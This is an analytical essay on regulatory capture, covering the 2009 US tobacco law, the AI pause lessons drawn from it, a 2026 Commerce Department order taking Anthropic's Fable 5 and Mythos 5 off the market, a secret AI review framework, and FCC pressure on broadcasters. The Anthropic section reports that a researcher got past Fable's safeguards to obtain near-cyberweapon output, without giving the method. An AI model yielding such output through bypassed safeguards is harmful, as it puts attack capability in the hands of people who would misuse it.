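| On the market on 15 February 2007 and unchanged since | Nothing | No review needed |
| Launched after that date but before 22 March 2011, with a report filed by the deadline | Substantial equivalence | Yes, unless the FDA refused |
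| Launched later, but similar to an older product | Substantial equivalence | No |
| Too different from any older product | A benefit to public health, in a full application | No |

A product was "substantially equivalent" if it had the same characteristics as an older one, or if its differences did not raise different questions of public health. The older product had to have been on the market on the 2007 date or have passed the same test. Changing a cigarette's paper, filter or ingredients generally made it a new product, so the clause also restricted Philip Morris. The FDA could exempt minor changes to additives.

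A full application had to show that selling the product was "appropriate for the protection of public health", taking account of both smokers and non-smokers. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) said it was difficult to imagine how a new conventional cigarette could pass. A newcomer therefore had to imitate an older cigarette or meet a standard that Marlboro never had to meet.

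The second way the bill could freeze market shares was by limiting advertising. It ended brand sponsorship of sporting and cultural events, and confined advertisements to black text on white in publications with many young readers. A Reynolds spokeswoman told Higgins that if companies can say less to customers, "whatever trend is in place is likely to stay in place". A smoker who has never heard of a new brand will probably keep buying a familiar one. The limits turned out to be weaker than the rivals feared, because Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued, and the federal courts struck down the ban on colour and images before it took effect.

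The cut-off date looks suspicious because lawmakers had reintroduced the bill on that day, 15 February 2007, and never updated the date. Senator Richard Burr, whose state of North Carolina was home to Reynolds and Lorillard, said in the *Congressional Record* (2009) that somebody had been "too lazy to change the bill". But there is also a good reason to use the day a bill appears, because a later cut-off lets companies rush products onto the market once they know about the rule.

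The law's 21-month window for newer products encouraged such a rush. Congress had added the window because the industry worried that the FDA would need time to hire staff and set up its reviews.

### The queue at the FDA

According to GAO's *New Tobacco Products* (2013), the FDA had received 3,788 reports claiming substantial equivalence by 7 January 2013. Of these, 3,165 were filed in time for their products to stay on sale during the review, including 3,115 that arrived in the last three weeks before the deadline. Companies had also filed 23 requests to exempt minor changes, but no full applications.

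The FDA made its first decisions in June 2013, about three years after the first report arrived. It refused four products and allowed two, both Newport cigarettes made by Lorillard, so Philip Morris was not the first company to have a product allowed. Companies had by then withdrawn 136 products, according to NAQC (2013).

Most of the delay came before scientists looked at a product. For products already on sale, the median report took about 21 months to pass two preliminary checks, which established whether the FDA regulated the product and whether any information was missing. For products not yet on sale, the median was six months. The FDA had given these products priority because their makers could not sell them while waiting.

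The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide full applications but set no limit for deciding substantial equivalence. The title of Clissold (2013) is *When Is a Very, Very Long Delay the Same Thing as a Ban?*, and under this law the delay acted as a ban only on products that missed the deadline for staying on sale during review. Suppose two companies make the same cigarette, each could earn $1 million a month from it, and the FDA takes 20 months to decide. The company that launched in time earns $20 million during the review, while the company that launched a month too late earns nothing from an equally dangerous cigarette.

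The industry and the FDA blamed each other for the delay. FDA officials told GAO that most reports were incomplete, and that the agency had sent letters about missing information in 2,559 cases. Companies replied that the FDA had published its guidance on 5 January 2011, only 11 weeks before the deadline. The FDA also had slow computers and too few trained reviewers, though by late 2012 it had spent less than half of the nearly $1.1 billion it had collected in fees from the industry.

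The new office had only 12 scientific staff in June 2010 and faced more than 3,000 reports the following March, which explains much of the delay. Nothing here suggests that Philip Morris engineered it, but a backlog can protect incumbents even if nobody intends it to. In April 2018, seven years after the deadline, the FDA was still changing how it reviewed the products that had stayed on sale. It dropped about 1,500 of them from review, and they could remain on the market (FDA, 2018).

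### Menthol and the clove cigarettes

The law banned fruit, spice and sweet flavours in cigarettes from September 2009 but exempted menthol. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of a market worth about $70 billion. More than three-quarters of African American smokers used them, compared with about a quarter of white smokers. Seven former health secretaries, from both parties, had urged Congress to ban menthol too.

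According to the Congressional Research Service, observers widely believed that the menthol exception was made to secure Philip Morris's support. Lorillard fought the law, but it owned Newport, the best-selling menthol brand, and so gained more from the exception than Philip Morris, which apparently negotiated it. Anyone who assumed that the biggest beneficiary had negotiated the exception would therefore have picked the wrong company.

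The law hurt foreign makers of clove cigarettes. Clove cigarettes had only about 0.1% of the US cigarette market, and nearly all of them came from Indonesia. Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2010, arguing that the United States had banned a foreign flavour and spared a domestic one.

Indonesia won its main argument before a WTO panel in 2011 and again on appeal in 2012. The judges found that clove and menthol cigarettes were similar products, because both flavours mask the harshness of tobacco, which makes it easier to start smoking. The United States argued that a menthol ban would leave millions of addicted smokers seeking treatment or buying on the black market. The appeal judges rejected this because menthol smokers could still get nicotine from ordinary cigarettes. The panel accepted that banning clove cigarettes served a legitimate health purpose, so the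 United States could have complied by banning menthol as well. Instead it kept menthol exempt and settled with Indonesia in 2014.

The 2009 law exempted menthol cigarettes from its flavor ban but left the FDA free to ban them later. The agency's scientific advisers concluded in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes would benefit public health. The FDA did not propose a ban until 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025, leaving the exemption in force more than 15 years after the law passed.

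### E-cigarettes and the 2007 cut-off

Burr had warned that the law would protect the most dangerous products and keep out safer ones, including e-cigarettes. The prediction was wrong at first, because the new rules automatically covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. E-cigarette companies could sell freely until the FDA extended the rules to them in 2016.

The FDA then applied the same February 2007 cut-off to e-cigarettes. Hardly any were on the American market by then, so their makers had no older product to compare them with and had to file full applications. Companies applied for millions of products, counting each flavour and nicotine strength separately, and the FDA rejected almost all of them. By July 2025 it had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, from four companies.

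| Brand | Company | First authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Vuse | Reynolds | October 2021 |
| Logic | Japan Tobacco | March 2022 |
| NJOY | NJOY, which Altria bought in 2023 | April 2022 |
| Juul | Juul Labs | July 2025 |

Three of the four brands now belong to large cigarette companies. NJOY was independent when the FDA first authorised its products, and Altria later paid about $2.75 billion for the company. An incumbent that can afford to buy an authorised company does not have to win permission itself. In 2013, the industry told GAO that small manufacturers lacked the money for the studies a full application required.

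The FDA had a public reason for refusing sweet and fruity flavours, their popularity with teenagers, and in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that the agency had unfairly changed its requirements for applicants. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the cigarette companies controlled the FDA's decisions. The authorised companies also didn't get the market to themselves, because shops went on selling large numbers of unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, many of them from China.

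### Whether the leader gained and whether people stopped smoking

Philip Morris still had about half of the cigarette market five years after the law passed, according to Altria's *2014 Annual Report*. This is consistent with the rivals' prediction that the law would freeze the market, but also with the law having no effect on market shares. Altria told its shareholders that Marlboro's share had reached a record 41.6% in 2008, the year before the law passed, so Philip Morris might have pulled further ahead without the law.

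Profits are also hard to interpret. Altria earned $4.87 billion from cigarettes in 2008 and $5.06 billion in 2009, and it reported $5.45 billion for 2010. But its *2009 Annual Report* shows that the group's total operating income had already risen from $4.1 billion in 2005 to $4.9 billion in 2008, before the law passed.

In the third quarter of 2025, the number of cigarettes Altria sold fell by about 9%, yet its smoking business made $2.96 billion, according to Zacks Equity Research's *MO Expands Smokeable Margins to 64% as Cigarette Volumes Fall 9%* (2025). That is more than half of what its cigarettes earned in all of 2009, before adjusting for inflation. Altria had raised its prices, which is easier if new competitors cannot enter the market. But addiction and brand loyalty also let a company raise prices, and Reynolds had removed a major competitor by buying Lorillard in 2015.

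The law did not wipe out small cigarette companies either. Altria's *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026) reports that discount brands from outside the three big manufacturers held 16.0% of the market, up 0.7 percentage points in a year. The grandfather clause that protected Marlboro also let small companies keep selling their old brands.

The share of US adults who smoked fell from 20.6% in 2009 to about 11% in 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Among high-school students, the rate fell from 15.8% in 2011 to 1.7% in 2024. In the Senate debate, Burr had compared two official forecasts of the 2016 smoking rate, 15.97% without the law and 17.80% with it, and concluded that doing nothing would work better. The forecasts came from different agencies, so the gap between them was poor evidence of the law's effect. The actual adult rate in 2016 was 15.5%, lower than both forecasts.

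It is unclear how much credit the law deserves for the decline in smoking. Smoking had been falling for decades, a separate law raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack in April 2009, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes. Several of the law's strongest measures have also had little chance to work. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts how cigarette companies used lawsuits to block the picture warnings the FDA proposed in 2011 and then to postpone a second set. But the industry's fees did pay for large advertising campaigns against smoking, although Burr had told the Senate that the bill contained no education.

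### Capture and the public health defence

The evidence that Philip Morris influenced this law is much stronger than the evidence that NIH abused its exceptions to the virus research pause. Internal documents show what the company wanted, and both supporters and critics describe the law as a compromise with it. The menthol exception is the clearest possible case of capture, because it departed from the law's health purpose and contemporaries linked it to the company's support. However, the Congressional Research Service reports that link as a widely held view and does not provide a record of the bargain.

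The grandfather clause is weaker evidence of capture, because Congress would probably have protected existing brands whatever Philip Morris wanted. Taking all cigarettes off the market would have left about 40 million smokers without a legal supply.

Health campaigners did not deny that the market leader might benefit, but Vince Willmore of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids told Higgins, "What's important is that we shrink the total market for tobacco products." For example, if total sales fell from 100 to 50 while the leader's share rose from 50% to 60%, the leader's sales would fall from 50 to 30. Its rivals would be worse off, and perhaps the leader would be too, but fewer people would smoke.

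In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) accept part of this defence. They think that even a perfect health law would have helped Philip Morris by preserving the status quo, but they object that health groups settled for too little. The bill's basic terms were set when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and its supporters did not reopen them after the Democrats won in 2008. The paper called for, among other changes, removing the industry's non-voting representatives from the FDA's scientific committee. Supporters could reply that reopening the bargain might have lost them the bill, as happened with McCain's in 1998.

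### What a similar clause would do in an AI pause

If a pause barred new AI models but let released ones stay on sale, models released before the cut-off date would become more valuable to the labs, much as finished data centres would under the data centre moratorium. A lab with a nearly finished model would have a strong reason to release it before the deadline, perhaps with less safety testing than it had planned. Tobacco companies filed more than 3,000 reports in three weeks under similar pressure. Congress could reduce the rush by setting the cut-off at the day the bill was introduced, with no later window for releases.

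Officials would also need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Labs constantly change their models, both to fix faults and to add abilities. A strict rule would stop a lab from repairing a dangerous flaw, but a loose one would let it build a much stronger model through small updates. A test of "substantial equivalence" would favour labs that already had a strong model to compare against. If reviewers had no deadline, a newcomer could run out of money while waiting for an answer, while the leading labs kept collecting subscriptions.

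The tobacco law also exempted old products from the health test that new ones had to pass. Under an AI pause with the same flaw, a lab could keep selling a model that helps people make weapons, while a competitor could not release a safer one. Congress could avoid this by requiring released models to pass the same safety tests as new ones within a fixed time or be withdrawn. The leading labs would still gain from the cut-off, but they could also lose models they already sell.

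## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models off the market

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals use two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide within hours. The department restored access for selected organisations two weeks later and withdrew the order on 30 June. Because there was no pause statute, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided himself whom to stop, whom to exempt and when to lift the order. By contrast, Congress had debated the tobacco law for years, and anyone could read its exemptions.

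### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic announced Mythos in April, warned that it was unusually good at hacking and offered it only to selected users. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, but with safeguards meant to stop users from accessing the dangerous ones. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

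A researcher at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. Americans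 at home could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick a list of questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether rival models had the same capability, whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume.

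Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use the model too. Fable stayed off the market. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". For a few days, a security company on the list could use a model that its unlisted competitors could not buy, and Lutnick alone could end that advantage without giving a reason.

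Lutnick withdrew the order four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic had promised to let the government test future frontier models before release. It had also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. The company that reported the flaw in Fable will therefore help write the standard for judging such flaws.

### A licence requirement by private letter

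The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict exports of goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The bureau can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation usually requires.

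The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the bureau require a licence if an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

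According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Commerce can therefore impose an export licence requirement on its own, but a company that applies for the licence also has to satisfy the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications.

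It is also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things the government might be trying to control.

1. **The weights.** These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. They fit export law best. But a customer of a hosted model never receives them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
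2. **The answers.** The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking certain answers. It would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them.
3. **Access to the running model.** The letter apparently aimed at this, and here the law is weakest.

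In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could reply that access might gradually hand over the technology itself, because a foreign lab can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that a skilled programmer can, with great effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain".

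Lutnick withdrew the order before any court had settled whether it was legal. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, had sued a week earlier, on 23 June. Anthropic obeyed the order at once. A funding round in May had valued the company at $965 billion, and it had recently filed to sell shares to the public, so it could hardly spend months in court with its best product off the market. A government can therefore stop a company with an order of doubtful legality if fighting the order would hurt the company more than obeying it.

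### A cyberweapon or a minor flaw

David Sacks gave the government's side in public. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", leaving export controls as a last resort. Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

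Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Testers inside and outside the government had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that no lab can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government had given the company only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no details.

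Each side had an interest in its own version of events. Anthropic was defending a product it had just launched, and it could judge only the evidence it had seen. Officials may have known of worse results that they did not share, and even a minor demonstration can reveal a serious weakness. Anthropic had also helped the government's case by publicly warning for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

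The claim about GPT-5.5 is easier to check than the rest. Running both models on the same tasks would show whether they perform about equally or Fable does much better. The four House members asked for this comparison. Kessler told the committee that the government "makes its own independent assessments" and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office responsible. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He may be right, but without seeing the assessment, nobody outside the government can tell whether it covered any model except Anthropic's.

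### Did the government single out Anthropic?

Suspicion about the order's motives rests largely on an earlier quarrel. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Sacks had accused the company of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the June order proved that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities.

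All this shows hostility, but it doesn't show that hostility caused the order. Hegseth did not run the Commerce Department, and he was commenting on a decision already made. The first complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose on its large investment in Anthropic if the company did badly. Amazon also develops its own AI models, so its interests are mixed. The government gave way after 18 days, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to ruin Anthropic.

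The best evidence that the government did not single out Anthropic is how it treated OpenAI. On 26 June, the day Lutnick readmitted the trusted partners, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. Altman said the company had planned to release it to everyone but limited the launch at the government's request. The administration cleared the model on 8 July, and OpenAI released it generally the next day.

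| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after Fable's public launch | Before the launch |
| Form | Order, with threatened penalties | Request |
| Who had access first | More than 100 listed organisations (Mythos only) | A small group whose names OpenAI gave the government |
| Wait for general access | 19 days from the order (Fable) | 13 days from the limited launch |

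So officials did restrict a second lab, though more gently. The difference may only reflect how the two companies responded. If Anthropic refused a request and OpenAI agreed to one, a government that asks first and orders later would have treated them this way even without a grudge. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a lab that refused. The request to OpenAI also came after two weeks of complaints that the government was persecuting Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of what officials were thinking on 12 June.

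OpenAI clearly benefited from the shutdown. It was racing Anthropic to go public, and its rival's best models were unavailable or restricted for more than two weeks. There is no sign that OpenAI asked for the shutdown. When it later faced a similar process itself, it objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm.

Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Ball called it "cartoonish" either way, since the same administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, attacks the administration's policy in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), but concedes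 that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

### The unpublished framework of August

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models. A lab could give the government access for up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted partners who would also get the model early. The order stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing". But it let the government classify the test that determines which models count as "covered", and gave that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency.

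Officials finished the detailed framework at the start of August and declined to publish it, so the little the public knows comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Several officials conduct each review, with no single office in charge. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was already considering extending it to them.

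OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and on 4 August the White House went through the finished version with invited companies. Uninvited companies did not learn what it contained. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. A lab that knows the framework's limits can plan its tests, customers and launch dates around them, while a newcomer may discover a limit only by crossing it. The disadvantage is small for now, because most companies with weaker models will probably fall outside the framework, but it would matter most to a company about to catch up.

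Some secrecy is justified. A lab that knew the exact test could train its model to pass, and a hostile government could learn from it which abilities worry the United States. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepts that officials may need to classify the test but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them. One record is the seven-page framework. Another is a draft executive order, the only record the government lists on the legal authority for the programme. The other 28 are messages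 to AI labs, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The government justifies withholding those 28 messages by arguing that the names come from confidential customer lists submitted for national security purposes. If so, a company has to be a lab's customer before officials will consider it as a partner, and either the lab or the government can keep it out. The lab might leave out a start-up that competes with its other products, and officials might reject a company that has offended the administration. Neither company could easily find out why, or even learn that a competitor was on the list.

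Writing for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner calls the whole arrangement a licensing system in practice, and he repeated the description in October in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, had already made a similar criticism, describing the June order as involuntary preapproval.

Unlike a licensing system, the framework leaves a lab legally free to release its model if officials do nothing, because the review under the June executive order ends after 30 days at most. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay away from the voluntary process. A lab that has seen Fable taken off the market will probably wait for clear approval, however long that takes. The framework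 would then work as a licensing system, but without the published criteria or right of appeal that licence applicants would normally expect.

In early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep it so.

### Why the motive remains unknown

The three questions about capture are harder to apply here than to the virus research pause or the tobacco law, because there is no pause statute and the public purpose has to be taken from export law. Export law exists partly to keep dangerous technology away from hostile armed forces. Restricting a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them fits that purpose well.

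Whether the order departed from the purpose of export controls depends on the disputed comparison with GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 was as easy to misuse as Fable, stopping only Fable and Mythos left the danger in place and punished one company for it. If Fable was much easier to misuse, the order did what export controls are for. The order's worldwide reach proves little by itself. It looks excessive for a power concerned with countries such as China and Russia, but a Chinese agent can open an account from London.

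The third question is whether the beneficiary caused the departure. The most likely beneficiary is the administration, which gained early access to Anthropic's future models and showed every other lab what might happen to those that refuse. Several of its officials had also openly disliked the company. To show that the administration issued the order for these reasons, though, an investigator would need the technical assessment, the exchanges between Commerce, the White House and the Pentagon before 12 June, and a record of what officials asked Anthropic to do and how it answered. NIH published its exception procedure and disclosed how many exceptions it had granted, but Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials described their evidence only verbally.

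The secrecy is poor evidence of a bad motive, because officials would hide the details either way, if their case was strong because the details might help hackers, or if it was weak to avoid embarrassment. Capture is therefore unproven, and will remain so as long as the government can keep the records closed.

Even without knowing the motive for the order, any other lab thinking of refusing a request from this administration now has to consider that its newest model could be off the market by the end of the day. Some will agree, and the public may never learn what the government asked for.

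## Broadcast licences and the favouring of a political party

When a company needs a government's permission, the government can influence it without refusing permission, because the company will change its behaviour to keep that permission. The June order gave AI labs a reason to stay on good terms with one administration. American broadcasters have long been in that position, since every television and radio station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose chair the president picks. Under Richard Nixon and Donald Trump, broadcasters that had angered the president had to fight for their licences.

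### Why a licence matters even if nobody loses one

Station licences now last eight years, and the FCC rarely takes one away, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). The FCC's threats could still influence stations without changing that record, because a station that gives in keeps its licence.

Suppose a licence has the value $V$, and its owner believes that offending the government raises the chance of losing it by $p$. Fighting for the licence would cost $L$ in legal fees. An owner who cares only about money will give way if the cost of doing so, $c$, is small enough:

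$$c < pV + L.$$

If the licence is worth $500 million, and a fight over renewal would add a 2% risk of losing it and $5 million in legal fees, the owner would give up as much as $15 million to avoid the fight. Dropping one guest from a talk show costs far less. The FCC then renews the licence on schedule, and outsiders may never know that anything happened.

Politicians other than a president can also apply this kind of pressure, and it can serve a good end. In 1972 a New Jersey coalition led by a Democratic senator, Harrison Williams, opposed the licence renewals of two New York television stations and threatened four others. *Post-Newsweek first victim in 1973 challenge season* (Broadcasting, 1973) reports that all six agreed to cover New Jersey more and the coalition dropped its case. Viewers in New Jersey probably benefited, but a party could use the same threat to get more favourable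 coverage.

Vague rules make the threat stronger. Stations must operate in "the public interest", a standard the think tank TechFreedom calls "hopelessly vague" in its *Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026). An owner can't be sure that any political programme meets this standard.

### Nixon and the Washington Post's stations

On 15 September 1972, a grand jury indicted seven men over the break-in at the Democratic Party's Watergate offices. That evening Nixon discussed the case with his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, and the White House lawyer John Dean. The Washington Post was investigating the break-in, and Nixon predicted "damnable, damnable problems" for the newspaper, according to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting*. He pointed out that the Post owned a television station and would "have to get it renewed", meaning the station's licence.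 When Dean remarked that outsiders were applying more often for licences that other companies held, Nixon replied, "And it's going to be God damn active here."

Licences lasted three years at the time, and anyone could apply for one when it came up for renewal. Around the start of 1973, four groups applied for the licences of the Post's two Florida stations, WJXT in Jacksonville and WPLG in Miami.

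| Applicant | Station | Political ties | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Television Broadcasting | WJXT | Its president had been Nixon's chief fundraiser in Florida | Its chairman had clashed with the station over a business tax |
| Trans-Florida Television | WJXT | A former lawyer for Nixon's campaign put its organisers in touch with a law firm; its president had worked for George Wallace, a Democrat | Its president accused the station of slanting the news |
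| St. Johns Broadcasting | WJXT | None reported | Local ownership of a profitable station |
| Tropical Florida Broadcasting | WPLG | One owner had lent his house to Vice President Agnew | Its president had belonged to a group that tried for the same channel in 1970 |

D'Alemberte (2002), in *A Rememberance of Courage*, has little doubt that the challengers meant to punish the Post for its Watergate reporting. He was one of the stations' lawyers and hardly neutral, but he points out that Florida had some 30 television stations and only the two owned by the Post faced challenges. Nixon's press secretary denied that the White House had encouraged the Jacksonville fundraiser's group.

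The tape shows that Nixon expected and welcomed the challenges, but it contains no order to file them. Several applicants had their own quarrels with the stations, and the 1970 attempt to win the Miami channel came two years before the break-in. But local quarrels don't easily explain why all four groups chose the same company. The applicants may have filed without instructions because they guessed that a hostile White House improved their chances.

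The four groups budgeted $850,000 between them for legal fees. The Post's share price fell from $38 to $16 or $17 in the months after they filed. The stock market also fell sharply in 1973, so the challenges were probably not the only cause. Katharine Graham, who ran the company, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* (1997) that defending the licences cost well over $1 million and took two and a half years.

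The FCC renewed both licences. Dean Burch, who chaired the FCC when the groups filed, had once chaired the Republican National Committee, but D'Alemberte credits him with acting independently. D'Alemberte also says that Graham wanted no talk of compromise and that the stations began covering the news more aggressively.

The Nixon administration also offered broadcasters a reward. In December 1972 Clay Whitehead, director of the White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy, announced a bill that would lengthen licences to five years and protect their holders from rival applicants. In the same speech he attacked network news and told local stations to take more responsibility for what the networks sent them. The bill, which never became law, is some evidence against a White House plot, since it would have made challenges like those in Florida harder. But it also gave every station owner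 a reason to please the administration.

### Brendan Carr, mergers and ABC

Trump made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025. Broadcasters that merge need the commission's approval to transfer their licences, so Carr had a second permission to grant or withhold.

In July 2025 Paramount, the owner of CBS, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit in which Trump accused CBS of deceptively editing an interview with Kamala Harris. Paramount was waiting for the FCC to approve its merger with the film company Skydance. Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes. The FCC approved the merger about three weeks after the settlement. Carr said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the approval and welcomed Skydance's promises as a way to restore trust in the news. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, voted against the merger and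 objected to government control over newsroom decisions.

That September, Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host on ABC, angered conservatives with remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr warned that the FCC would have "additional work" to do if the companies did not deal with Kimmel themselves, as ABC (2026) recounts in a court complaint. Within hours, the station owner Nexstar dropped the show and ABC suspended it until the following week.

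Nexstar, which was seeking FCC approval to buy its rival Tegna, said it alone had decided to drop Kimmel. The FCC later approved the purchase, but a federal court in California then barred the companies from combining their operations any further, according to an FCC filing. The satellite company DirecTV and several states had sued under antitrust law to stop the merger. Carr already favoured looser limits on station ownership, so the approval does not show that Nexstar got anything in return for dropping Kimmel.

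In April 2026, the day after Trump objected to more of Kimmel's comments, the FCC gave ABC's eight stations 30 days to apply for renewal, although their licences were not due for review until 2028. The commission had not used its power to review licences early in more than half a century, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026).

Carr attributed the early review to an FCC investigation into whether Disney, ABC's owner, discriminated against people through its diversity programmes. FCC rules allow an early review if the commission considers it essential to an investigation. Carr also argued that broadcasters owe the public something in return for free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars, as Noveck (2026) reported in *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*. In court, the FCC asked the judge to let the review finish and called any effects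 on ABC's programmes "self-inflicted", according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*.

ABC called the review retaliation and told the court that it had already changed its behaviour. It said it had streamed a speech by Trump in July that it would otherwise have left out, and had put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, on YouTube instead of on television. *The View*, a daytime talk show, had stopped inviting candidates before the midterm elections. ABC had a reason to stress these changes, because it needed to show harm. The licence review may not explain all of them, but the other pressure, Carr's attempt to make *The View* give rival candidates equal time, also came from the FCC.

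On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan, a Biden appointee, blocked the review and wrote that it was "not a close case". She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and noted that Disney had answered every question in the diversity investigation. The FCC argued that ABC could not sue until the commission refused to renew a licence. AliKhan replied that the early proceedings alone were enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness".

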